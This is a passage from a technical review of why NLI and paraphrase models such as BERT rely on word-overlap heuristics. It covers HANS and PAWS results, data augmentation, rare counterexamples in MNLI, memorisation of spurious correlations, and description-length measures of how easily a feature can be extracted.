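Before this experiment, the main argument for blaming the training data rather than the model was that BERT succeeded at subject-verb agreement but failed on HANS. McCoy and colleagues also cited a similar contrast in recurrent networks. An earlier study had found little sign that InferSent's sentence vectors encoded how words combine, although the same type of network did learn such structure from tasks that required it.

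Augmentation tests the argument more directly because it changes the data but not the architecture. Three of the four models went from near-total failure to near-total success, which is strong evidence that MNLI was a large part of the problem. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) reached a similar conclusion about BERT, calling its errors "a teaching failure" and attributing them only to the fine-tuning.

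SPINN did better than ESIM and DA on the subsequence and constituent counterexamples, although all three trained on the same data. This is the main evidence for limits of the model rather than gaps in the training data.

The advantage is small and uneven, though. Nearly all of SPINN's success on the constituent cases came from two subcases. It scored 29% on pairs such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran", and 20% on clauses joined by "or". DA, which has no information about word order or grammar, scored 14% on the first subcase, so some of SPINN's success may have come from words like "unless" rather than from the parse tree. Once the training data covered the HANS constructions, ESIM did at least as well as SPINN on every group of counterexamples. Parse trees may have helped a model learn slightly more from MNLI, but a model could learn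 the HANS templates without them.

Model size seems to have mattered more. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* reports that BERT-base scored 73% on pairs with subject and object exchanged, while BERT-large scored 99%. The base score is higher than the best of the 100 runs by McCoy and colleagues, so the training may have differed. Even so, it is hard to blame the fine-tuning data alone, because the larger pretrained model could apparently learn the distinction without added counterexamples. On passive sentences, however, even the large model scored only 30%.

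McCoy and colleagues noted that BERT had been trained on far more text than the other three models, so its lead before augmentation might be due to that text and not to its architecture. The most defensible conclusion is that MNLI was insufficient for these 2019 models, and that how far it fell short depended on each model's architecture, its earlier training, or both.

### Leaving some subcases out

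After training on HANS templates, a model could score perfectly on HANS just by memorising the templates. To check this, McCoy and colleagues retrained each model five more times. Each time they left out six of the thirty subcases, one for each combination of heuristic and label, and tested the model on those six.

The table shows some of BERT's results, in percent. The last column gives accuracy on a subcase after training on MNLI and the 24 subcases that remained in that run.

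| Premise and hypothesis | Entailed? | MNLI only | Subcase left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | No | 0 | 100 |
| "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" / "The senator saw the actor" | No | 1 | 93 |
| "Probably the artists saw the authors" / "The artists saw the authors" | No | 8 | 84 |
| "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" / "The lawyers advised the manager" | Yes | 100 | 96 |
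| "The managers heard the secretary resigned" / "The managers heard the secretary" | No | 2 | 10 |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | No | 0 | 0 |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" | Yes | 100 | 0 |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" / "The banker ran" | Yes | 100 | 3 |

The adverbs are the best example of transfer. BERT saw no "probably" or "certainly" pairs during this training, yet it labelled most pairs of each kind correctly. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the other subcases had taught it to stop relying on the constituent heuristic and to consider the adverb instead. BERT presumably learned the adverbs' meanings from pretraining or MNLI.

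Augmentation can create a new heuristic, as the results on passives show. In the run without entailed passives, the training set still included 1,000 passives labeled "non-entailment". BERT may have learned that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis, which would explain the fall from 100% to 0%. The reverse happened in the run that kept the entailed passives and left out the non-entailed ones. All four models scored 0% on each passive subcase when it was left out.

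Something similar seems to have happened with "because". In the same run, BERT scored 100% on the pairs with words such as "unless", where the first clause is not entailed. It must have answered "non-entailment" to nearly every pair with this structure, whichever word came first.

Averages over all the subcases help separate real transfer from a general shift towards "non-entailment". When the tested subcases were left out of the added training examples, BERT's average on the counterexamples rose from 12% to 56% and its average on the entailed pairs fell from 98% to 73%, so its accuracy over both groups rose from 55% to 64%. ESIM's rose from 50% to 53%, which is close to guessing. ESIM had matched BERT when the training data covered every subcase, so its perfect score depended much more than BERT's on having seen each template.

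### Transfer to comparisons

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparisons from Dasgupta and colleagues' challenge set. HANS has no comparatives and uses a different vocabulary. Many of the comparisons are also implausible, such as one between a nasty cat and a "dog with glasses in a white dress".

On short comparisons where the premise does not entail the hypothesis, BERT scored 28% after training on MNLI alone and 73% after training on MNLI plus examples of all thirty HANS subcases. On long ones, it rose only from 26% to 33%. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the gain was smaller because most HANS sentences are short. BERT scored 100% on the entailed pairs before and after the examples were added, so it had not become more reluctant to answer "entailment" here. But these pairs are easy, because the hypothesis repeats the premise.

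### Teaching one construction and testing others

The HANS-like examples covered every construction in the test, so training on them could not show whether BERT already had the syntactic knowledge or learned it from the 30,000 new pairs. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) designed an experiment to distinguish these two explanations.

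According to the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, BERT's pretrained weights lack some of the syntactic information that HANS requires. If so, BERT has to learn from scratch how each construction affects inference. It should need many examples, and training on one construction should do little to improve performance on the others. According to the Missed Connection Hypothesis, BERT already extracts the information, but its training data contains too few examples of how to use it for inference. In that case, a few examples of one construction should improve performance on several. Both hypotheses can be true, for different constructions.

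Min and colleagues made their new examples by changing sentences from MNLI. Inversion swaps the subject and object, so "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" becomes "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Passivization turns an active sentence into a passive one. They paired each changed sentence with either the original MNLI premise or the sentence it was made from. When they paired an inverted sentence with the sentence it was made from, the two had essentially the same words in a different order.

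They did not check whether the generated examples were natural or whether the labels were always right. Inversion, which swaps subject and object, produced "A lot of noise made the carriage", for example. They also assumed that inversion always removes the entailment, although if a buyer met a seller, the seller presumably met the buyer.

They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these examples to MNLI, so even the largest set was less than 0.5% of the training data. They fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each set size for the most successful method and 5 times for the others. Their baseline was the average score of the 100 earlier runs on MNLI alone, which was 28% on the lexical overlap counterexamples. The single run in the original HANS experiment had scored 16%.

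Inversion paired with the unchanged sentence worked best, raising accuracy on the lexical overlap counterexamples to 46%, 71% and 73% at the three sizes. When inversion was paired with the original MNLI premise, accuracy reached only 44% at the largest size and fell to 7% with 101 examples. Pairs that use the original premise often differ in wording as well as order, so they are probably weaker evidence against the overlap heuristic. As a control, Min and colleagues also added sentences with shuffled words and random labels, which did not reliably improve accuracy. MNLI accuracy stayed at about 84% throughout.

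The table gives the results of the best method by construction, in percent. The first five rows are lexical overlap counterexamples.

| HANS pairs | Entailed? | None added | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object exchanged | No | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrases | No | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Relative clauses | No | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Conjunctions | No | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 |
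| Passives | No | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| All lexical overlap | Yes | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |
| All subsequence | No | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| All subsequence | Yes | 99 | 99 | 84 | 85 |
| All constituent | No | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| All constituent | Yes | 99 | 98 | 97 | 97 |

Only the first row covers sentences like the added examples. The Missed Connection Hypothesis predicts the gains on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions. BERT could hardly have learned how relative clauses work from about 400 inverted sentences, so it must already have encoded a good deal about them.

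Accuracy on the entailed pairs fell, as it did in the experiments with withheld subcases. With 1,215 examples, accuracy on the lexical overlap cases, counting entailed and non-entailed pairs together, rose from 62% to 75%, so most of the improvement on those counterexamples is real. The same measure rose by no more than two points for the subsequence and constituent cases, where most of the apparent gain on counterexamples came from answering "entailment" less often. However, BERT's accuracy rose from 2% to 50% on one subsequence subcase, which has pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" with "The managers heard the secretary".

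A mixture of inversion and passivization had the highest overall HANS score. With 405 examples in total, it reached 65%, compared with 63% for inversion alone and 57% for the baseline. It did less well on the lexical overlap counterexamples, at 64%, but still scored 92% on the entailed lexical overlap pairs.

Min and colleagues thought BERT might fail on the passives because of representational inadequacy, which would mean the fault is in its pretrained weights. Their best evidence is that accuracy on the non-entailed passives was only 1% after they added 1,215 passivized examples to the training set.

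The inverted examples may also have misled BERT, though. In those examples, the first sentence of a pair never entails the second when the nouns are swapped, but in HANS passives it does. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", but not "The authors supported the tourists", which keeps the nouns in order. A model that relied on noun order would get both wrong. BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 67%, and its accuracy on entailed and non-entailed passives together fell from about 50% to 40%, which is worse than guessing.

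Noun order cannot explain the other gains. A typical relative clause pair in HANS has the premise "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and the hypothesis "The banker called the tourists". The banker comes before the tourists in both sentences, yet accuracy on these pairs rose by 50 points. BERT seems to have learned something about grammatical structure from the inverted sentences, along with a cruder rule that hurt it on passives. The gains on relative clauses therefore suggest that BERT already had relevant knowledge from pretraining. The poor result on passives is weaker evidence that pretraining left a gap.

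## Rare counterexamples already in the training data

BERT fine-tuned on MNLI alone, with no added counterexamples, still averaged 28% on the lexical overlap counterexamples, so it had learned something that counts against the heuristics. This may be because MNLI itself contains a few pairs on which the heuristics fail. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) called such pairs minority examples and argued that pretrained models do better on challenge sets than models trained from scratch because they generalise better from these few pairs. In their view, pretraining does not help a model with patterns that are completely missing from its training data.

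### Counting the exceptions in MNLI

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs that support each heuristic and those that contradict it. Each row of the table includes the pairs in the rows below it. One counterexample has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency."

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share it gets right |
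|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Tu and colleagues counted 727 counterexamples to the lexical overlap heuristic, almost three times as many. Both groups looked for non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so their definitions do not explain the difference. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) found 2,139 supporting pairs and 241 contradicting ones in nearly the same training set, which is close to the lower count.

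The programs probably matched words differently, for instance in how they handled capitals, punctuation or repeated words. Tu and colleagues put 85% of their 727 pairs (about 618) in the lexical overlap category. If that category leaves out unbroken runs of the premise, as it does in HANS, the comparable figure for McCoy and colleagues is 261 − 72 = 189. Most of the extra pairs would then have a hypothesis that is not an unbroken run of the premise. A rule that let the hypothesis use a word more often than the premise does would add pairs of this kind, because such a hypothesis can't be an unbroken run. This explanation is a guess that the papers do not settle.

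Whichever count is right, getting all of these pairs wrong would barely lower a model's training accuracy. The MNLI training set has 392,702 pairs, so accuracy would fall by 0.19 percentage points (727 / 392,702) with the higher count and 0.07 with the lower one. Chance differences between training runs are larger than that, so a drop of this size would not be noticeable in an ordinary benchmark score.

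The counterexamples are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues pointed out that a model could handle these by learning to answer "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears. It could then keep the lexical overlap heuristic for all other pairs, and only 128 counterexamples would count against the heuristic.

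The strict heuristic does not help a model much either, since only about 2,400 training pairs (0.6%) have complete word overlap. Models more likely learn a graded version, in which more shared words make entailment more probable. Pairs with high but incomplete overlap would then also affect what the model learns, and there are many more of those.

### Paraphrases with the same words

Tu and colleagues also studied paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The usual training set is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which has over 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora. The heuristic is that two questions with the same words are paraphrases. It works for "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?", and for about 80% of the roughly 1,000 QQP pairs with identical words.

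Tu and colleagues counted 247 exceptions in QQP, but they give 228 when describing a later experiment. Either number is less than 0.07% of the 364,000 training pairs.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is a challenge set built around such exceptions. A program swapped words within a real sentence and kept the result if a language model rated it about as natural as the original. Human annotators then corrected the grammar and judged whether the two sentences were paraphrases. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" are not paraphrases. A Wikipedia version includes pairs made by translating sentences into German and back.

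PAWS-QQP, the version made from Quora questions, has 11,988 training pairs and 677 test pairs. About 31% of its pairs are paraphrases, so a model would score about 31% by always answering "paraphrase" and about 69% by never doing so. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after Zhang and colleagues added the PAWS-QQP training pairs to QQP.

| Model | QQP | PAWS-QQP, trained on QQP | PAWS-QQP, trained on both |
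|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| DA | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

Before the addition, every model scored about as badly as one that always answers "paraphrase". *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports a similar score for BERT, 32.2%. After the addition, ESIM and DA appear to have improved a great deal, but both still score slightly below a model that never answers "paraphrase". Only DIIN and BERT clearly learned to tell the pairs apart, and BERT's QQP accuracy did not change.

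DIIN has only 590,000 parameters and no pretrained language model, yet it came within about a point of BERT. Pretraining was evidently not essential once there were 12,000 counterexamples. Tu and colleagues studied training sets with only a few hundred counterexamples.

### What pretraining contributes

They compared four pretrained models with a copy of BERT-base that started from random weights. BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base (340 million against 110 million). RoBERTa was pretrained on about ten times as much text as BERT. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five runs.

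| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy rises with pretraining, model size and the amount of pretraining text. RoBERTa-large reached 77% after training on MNLI, while the model without pretraining learned nothing useful for HANS from the same pairs. That model was also 17 points worse than BERT-base on MNLI, so it may have failed partly because it is poor at NLI in general. On PAWS-QQP the pretrained models have no consistent advantage.

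*Generalization in NLI* (2021) also found that the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT, did better on HANS than the base versions. But increasing model size helped only above a certain point, as moving from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium made no difference.

BERT-base's 62.5% is well above the 53.8% that McCoy and colleagues obtained. Tu and colleagues attribute the improvement to longer fine-tuning. Three or four passes through MNLI are usually enough, but they allowed twenty. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

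They then tracked the minority examples separately, this time including every non-entailed pair in which at least 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. The training loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct labels, took more than fifteen passes to approach zero on these pairs, but fell much faster on the training set as a whole. On held-out MNLI pairs, accuracy on the minority examples levelled off around the tenth pass, compared with the fifth for all pairs.

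*Generalization in NLI* likewise found that longer fine-tuning improved HANS scores while hardly changing the larger models' MNLI accuracy. A researcher who stops training when the MNLI score stops improving may therefore blame the data or the architecture for a failure that more training on the same data would have reduced. Tu and colleagues also concluded that choosing models by their score on the original task can miss such improvements, though they had picked the best of the twenty passes that way themselves.

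### Removing the counterexamples

If the minority examples explain the HANS scores, removing those examples should lower the scores. To test this, Tu and colleagues sorted the non-entailed pairs in MNLI by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. They removed progressively more of these pairs, starting with those with the most overlap, and trained the models on the remaining data. As a control, they removed the same number of training pairs at random.

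Random removal did not noticeably affect HANS accuracy. Targeted removal lowered it for every model, and at the 6.4% mark most of the pretrained models were close to 50%, no better than the models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others.

The main text describes the 6.4% as a share of the counterexamples, but the chart's caption describes it as a fraction of the training data. The caption's version is much more plausible. It would mean that the experiment removed about 25,000 pairs, or roughly one in ten of all the non-entailed pairs in MNLI. The main text's version would mean that it removed only 47 of the 727 counterexamples and left 680 in place, and it is hard to believe that this would eliminate the benefit of pretraining.

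If it is right, the removed set was about 35 times as large as the 727 pairs with complete overlap, and most of its pairs had high but incomplete overlap. The experiment therefore shows that BERT's HANS score depends on this much larger group of non-entailed pairs with many shared words, but not that it depends on the 727 in particular. This fits the idea that models learn a graded form of the heuristic.

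The control could also have been stricter. Random removal takes pairs with all three labels, but targeted removal takes only non-entailed ones, which raises the share of entailed pairs in the training set from about 33% to 36%. Removing 25,000 non-entailed pairs with *low* overlap would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the overlap. But a shift of two or three points seems too small to explain a fall to chance.

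The removal experiment supports the claim that pretrained models keep following the heuristic when almost nothing in the training data contradicts it. Tu and colleagues concluded more broadly that pretrained models do not extrapolate to patterns they have not seen in training. We should read this conclusion narrowly, because BERT did carry over what it learned from one construction to another in the augmentation experiments, where the training set contained examples that contradicted the heuristic.

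The scores within HANS also support this. BERT-base averaged 75.8% on the lexical overlap pairs, counting both labels, but only 59.1% on the constituent pairs and 52.7% on the subsequence pairs. Most of the counterexamples in MNLI are of the lexical overlap kind, the one on which the model did best.

### Why PAWS is harder than HANS

QQP also contains a few hundred exceptions, so the minority-example account needs a reason why pretraining helped so little on PAWS-QQP. Tu and colleagues suggested that the exceptions in PAWS are harder to learn and that a model needs more of them. They fine-tuned the pretrained models on 11,990 examples from each challenge set and tested them on the rest. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS. On PAWS-QQP, accuracy rose slowly and reached only about 90% even with the full training set.

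Zhang and colleagues had seen the same slow progress when they mixed PAWS-QQP pairs into QQP. BERT and DIIN were still improving when the supply of about 12,000 pairs ran out.

PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and their grammatical structure is more deeply nested. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base were both less accurate on longer, more complex sentences. In one difficult pair, the first sentence is "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" and the second swaps "poor" and "rich".

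HANS and PAWS also differ in repetition, not only in length. In training, the models saw each HANS template hundreds of times, whereas the PAWS pairs come from real questions and don't follow a fixed list of templates. The two curves show that 12,000 examples help much more on one test than on the other, and we can't infer from the HANS curve how many natural counterexamples a model needs to learn the general rule.

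### Borrowing from other datasets

Tu and colleagues then asked whether training on related tasks could make up for a shortage of counterexamples. In multi-task learning, one model trains on several datasets at once, using a shared pretrained network and a separate final classification layer for each dataset. They added MNLI, SNLI and HANS when the target task was QQP, and SNLI, QQP and PAWS when it was MNLI.

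BERT-base improved from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS-QQP and from 62.5% to 68.2% on HANS. RoBERTa-base improved from 42.6% to 51.7% on PAWS-QQP but did not improve on HANS. Accuracy on the original tasks changed by at most one percentage point. BERT's gain on HANS came almost entirely from the lexical overlap pairs, where it rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. It stayed at about 53% on the subsequence pairs, which have few counterparts in MNLI.

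The obvious explanation is that the model learned about word order from the other challenge set. But leaving HANS out of the mixture lowered BERT's PAWS-QQP accuracy by only 0.6 points, while leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6. So Tu and colleagues tested whether the extra tasks had instead helped BERT learn from the counterexamples in QQP. They removed either the counterexamples or an equal number of random pairs from each dataset, with these results for BERT-base:

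| Removed from the training data | PAWS-QQP accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9 | |
| 228 counterexamples in QQP | 38.2 | −7.7 |
| 228 random pairs in QQP | 44.3 | −1.6 |
| 727 counterexamples in MNLI | 44.3 | −1.6 |
| 727 random pairs in MNLI | 45.0 | −0.9 |

Removing 228 pairs, about 0.06% of QQP, eliminated most of the benefit of multi-task learning. The counterexamples in MNLI mattered no more than random pairs from QQP. The QQP result is better evidence for the minority-example account than the HANS experiment, because the removed set is small and contains only pairs with exactly the same words.

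Tu and colleagues compared the 38.2% with the 36.1% that BERT got from ordinary training on all of QQP, but they did not report BERT's score from ordinary training without the 228 pairs. If that score also falls by several points, the counterexamples are important with or without the extra tasks, and multi-task learning may not be making better use of them.

The accuracy figures also don't show whether the model learned to recognize paraphrases or just answers "paraphrase" less often. About 69% of PAWS-QQP pairs are not paraphrases, so a model can raise its accuracy by answering "paraphrase" less often, even if it picks the pairs at random. All the scores in the table are well below the 69% or so that a model would get by never answering "paraphrase". The 228 pairs clearly affect how BERT treats questions with the same words, but BERT may not have learned much about which word orders change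 the meaning.

### When models memorise the exceptions

A model can also get a rare training example right by memorising it, without learning anything that carries over to new examples. Counterexamples memorised this way would not help on a challenge set. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this behaviour in image classifiers, and found that larger models were worse.

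Sagawa and colleagues used two datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. The minority examples are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, and very few of the blond people are men. Sagawa and colleagues gave each group of images equal total weight in training, regardless of its size, and measured the error on the group where the model did worst.

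On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the test images in its worst group. The largest networks got every training image right but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group in the test set. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit all the training images all had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

They explain this by how much a model has to memorise. A model with enough parameters can fit every training example in more than one way. It can rely on the background, which gives the right label for the majority of images, and memorise the minority, or it can rely on the bird and memorise the images in which the bird is hard to recognise. If the bird is harder to recognise than the background, the second option may require more memorising, because images with unclear birds are spread over the whole dataset.

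Sagawa and colleagues made this precise for a linear model that has many additional noise features, which it can use to memorise individual examples. Among all the solutions that fit the training set, training leads to the one with the smallest weights, and each memorised example adds to their size. Let n be the number of training examples and m the number of minority examples. With a, b and c as positive constants, the squared size of the weights satisfies:

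Using the misleading feature: size² ≤ a + b·m

Using the right feature: size² ≥ c·n

When m is much smaller than n, the first solution is smaller, so the model relies on the misleading feature and memorises the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues proved that a large enough model then has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds if at most one example in 2,001 belongs to the minority and the misleading feature is much less noisy than the right one. A model without the noise features can have a worst-group error below one-quarter in a comparable setting.

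In simulations with 3,000 examples, larger models did worse on the minority group when it made up 10% of the data and the right feature was much noisier than the misleading one. Both conditions mattered. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better, so discarding majority examples to balance the groups helped. A large model trained on a balanced 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of only 15.1%.

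*Generalization in NLI* gives a possible parallel in language. A model that did well on HANS after training on a selected subset of MNLI lost that ability when a further 13% of biased examples were added to its training data. The paper reports no such subset for BERT-base, so the effect may be specific to certain models.

Larger language models do better on HANS, but Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did worse when the rare groups had extra weight. The training method explains part of this difference. With ordinary training, which Tu and colleagues used, Sagawa and colleagues' image models did badly on the rare groups at every size.

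Pretraining seems to account for much of the rest. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained image and language models of many sizes without giving any group extra weight. Larger pretrained models did better on the worst group in both Waterbirds and MNLI. Models trained from scratch neither improved nor got worse with size.

The linear analysis suggests why pretraining would help. If a pretrained network already represents which noun is the subject and which is the object, the right feature is less noisy, and a model that uses it has fewer examples left to memorise. The few hundred counterexamples in MNLI may then be enough to make that solution the easier one. This explanation goes beyond what Sagawa and colleagues tested, since they used only images and simulated data. Pretraining is also not enough by itself. Their Waterbirds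 models used features from a pretrained image network, but those features stayed fixed, whereas Tu and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT's weights.

Tu and colleagues also have direct evidence that BERT was not only memorising. Its accuracy on held-out minority examples in MNLI, which it could not have memorised, kept rising for about ten passes through the training data. They left open why the pretrained models did not overfit to the few minority examples in that data.

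The memorisation account applies best when a model can fit all its training data, exceptions are rare, and the misleading cue is much easier to use than the right one. The minority-example account applies when pretraining has already made the right feature easy to use and the training set has enough exceptions to show that this feature matters. PAWS-QQP may fall between the two, since pretrained models had a few hundred exceptions to learn from and still did badly.

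You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for the parts of a network that store the minority examples in Waterbirds. Switching off up to three channels, which are small groups of weights, changed training accuracy by as much as 12 points on a minority group, but by at most about 2 points on the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed relatively stable, as we would expect if those channels had stored particular training images. *FairDropout* (2025) reports a related result for CelebA, where changing the prediction for a minority example required switching off fewer neurons than for a majority example.

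Memorisation can explain only part of the failure in the network that You and colleagues studied. The network correctly classified 48% and 70% of the training images in the two minority groups, and 36% and 57% of the test images. If it had memorised the exceptions, it would have done much better on the training images, so it seems to have relied on the background for many of them.

### Later tests on MNLI

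Zhang and Pavlick tested Llama-2-7B, a much larger language model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it on MNLI, then on pairs that another copy of the model had written. In one version of this synthetic data, every entailed pair had complete word overlap and no other pair did. As training went on, accuracy on the lexical overlap counterexamples in HANS dropped towards zero.

A larger pretrained model can therefore still adopt the heuristic when its latest training data contains no exceptions. But this dataset also made complete overlap a perfect guide to the label, whereas only 1.6% of the entailed pairs in MNLI have complete overlap. The result is what we would expect from the minority-example account, but it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the missing counterexamples and how much from the stronger cue.

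Zhang and Pavlick also sampled ordinary synthetic data without this filter, and it was less harmful. It contained about 11 supporting pairs for every counterexample, compared with about 9 in MNLI. HANS accuracy fell only in some settings, and further training on original MNLI pairs usually helped more or hurt less than training on this synthetic data.

Ravuru and Srivastava improved BERT's performance on HANS without adding any counterexamples. After ordinary training on MNLI, BERT-base scored 9.5% on the lexical overlap counterexamples. They then used product of experts, which combines the model with a simpler predictor that relies on the suspected shortcuts. Pairs that the simpler predictor already labels correctly contribute little to the model's training, so the exceptions have more influence.

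This raised accuracy on the lexical overlap counterexamples to 54.3%, though with a standard deviation of 19 points across the three runs. Accuracy on HANS as a whole rose from 52.4% to 63.8%, and MNLI accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The lexical overlap counterexamples are one-sixth of HANS, so they account for about 7.5 of the 11.4 points gained overall. Accuracy on the other pairs combined must also have risen, which would not have happened if the model had merely become less likely to answer "entailment".

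BERT-base could therefore learn more from MNLI than ordinary training had taught it, but the comparison does not show which pairs were responsible. Repeating the method without the high-overlap, non-entailed pairs would show whether the improvement depends on them.

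## How many counterexamples are needed, and which

ESIM needed only 100 examples to adapt to the word overlap test, while BERT was still improving on PAWS-QQP after about 12,000. This difference is hard to explain using natural datasets, because they differ in sentence length, vocabulary and much else. Several researchers therefore built artificial tasks where they controlled the heuristic, the intended rule and the number of counterexamples.

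### Two rules that fit the same data

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, trained a small recurrent network to label sequences of ten numbers as 1 or 0. The heuristic feature was the presence of the number 2. The intended feature, which always determined the label, was one of four patterns, such as a sequence that begins with the same number twice. Half of the initial 200,000 training sequences had both features and were labeled 1, and the other half had neither and were labeled 0. The network could label them all correctly by checking only for a 2.

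Jha and colleagues then added two kinds of counterexample. Heuristic-only examples contain a 2 but lack the pattern, so their label is 0. Intended-only examples have the pattern but no 2, so their label is 1. They tried ten amounts of each kind, from none to 100,000, in every combination.

A small number of counterexamples often did harm. With up to about 2,000 intended-only examples, or 1% of the training data, the network began to answer 1 for sequences without a 2, whether or not they had the pattern. It got more of the intended-only test sequences right, but did no better, and sometimes worse, on sequences with neither feature. Jha and colleagues concluded that it had swapped one rule about the number 2 for another. Accuracy improved on every kind of test sequence only with larger numbers of counterexamples.

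The kind of counterexample also mattered. Heuristic-only examples taught the network that a 2 was not enough for the label 1, but for the two hardest patterns it still seemed to treat a 2 as necessary. It still failed on many test sequences that had the pattern without a 2, but labelled the other kinds of test sequence correctly. Most augmentation experiments in language add only heuristic-only examples, such as non-entailed pairs with high word overlap, because templates can produce them easily. A test set with only this kind of counterexample would not reveal the remaining error.

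This failure is less likely with the strict overlap heuristic in MNLI, because more than 98% of the entailed pairs lack complete word overlap and so already show that entailment does not require it. In the artificial task, by contrast, the training data included the pattern without a 2 only if the researchers added such examples.

How many counterexamples the network needed depended heavily on the pattern. When the pattern was the presence of a 1, ten heuristic-only examples were enough, against 100,000 examples with both features. When the pattern was two equal numbers side by side, even as many heuristic-only examples as examples with both features were not enough. The network stopped relying on the 2 but did not learn to rely on the pattern, except in some runs with many intended-only examples.

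### Measuring how easy a feature is to extract

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that the number of counterexamples needed depends on how easily the model can extract the intended feature compared with the heuristic feature. They measured this with minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to communicate which inputs have a feature.

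Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have a set of sentences, but only the sender knows which ones have the feature. The sender transmits this information in blocks of labels. Each label in the first block costs one bit. After each block, both sides train the same classifier on all the labels sent so far, and the better it predicts the next block, the fewer bits that block costs. For two possible labels, the total is:

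MDL = n₁ − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1, …, B − 1

Here n₁ is the number of labels in the first block, B is the number of blocks, and pᵢ is the probability that a classifier trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels y of the next block, given its inputs x. A feature that the classifier learns from a few examples has a low MDL. With s for the heuristic feature and t for the intended one, Lovering and colleagues define:

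Relative extractability of t = MDL(s) / MDL(t)

A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract. One task was to decide whether a verb agrees with its subject. When the heuristic was that correct sentences begin with certain words, such as "often", BERT needed 12 bits for the heuristic and 150 for agreement, a ratio of 0.08. When the heuristic was that the verb agrees with the nearest noun, BERT needed 305 bits for the heuristic and 113 for agreement with the subject, a ratio of 2.7. Pretraining had apparently made subject agreement easier for BERT to extract than the nearest-noun heuristic.

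Description length also suggests why the number of counterexamples should matter. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the older, two-part form of the measure, in which the cost of a dataset D under a model M is:

L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the labels once the model is known. A heuristic has a short description, but every counterexample adds to L(D | M). Suppose the heuristic takes 20 bits to describe, the intended rule takes 320, and each exception to the heuristic adds 10. The intended rule has the shorter total when there are more than (320 − 20) / 10 = 30 counterexamples. If pretraining reduced the intended rule's description to 120 bits, this threshold would fall to 10.

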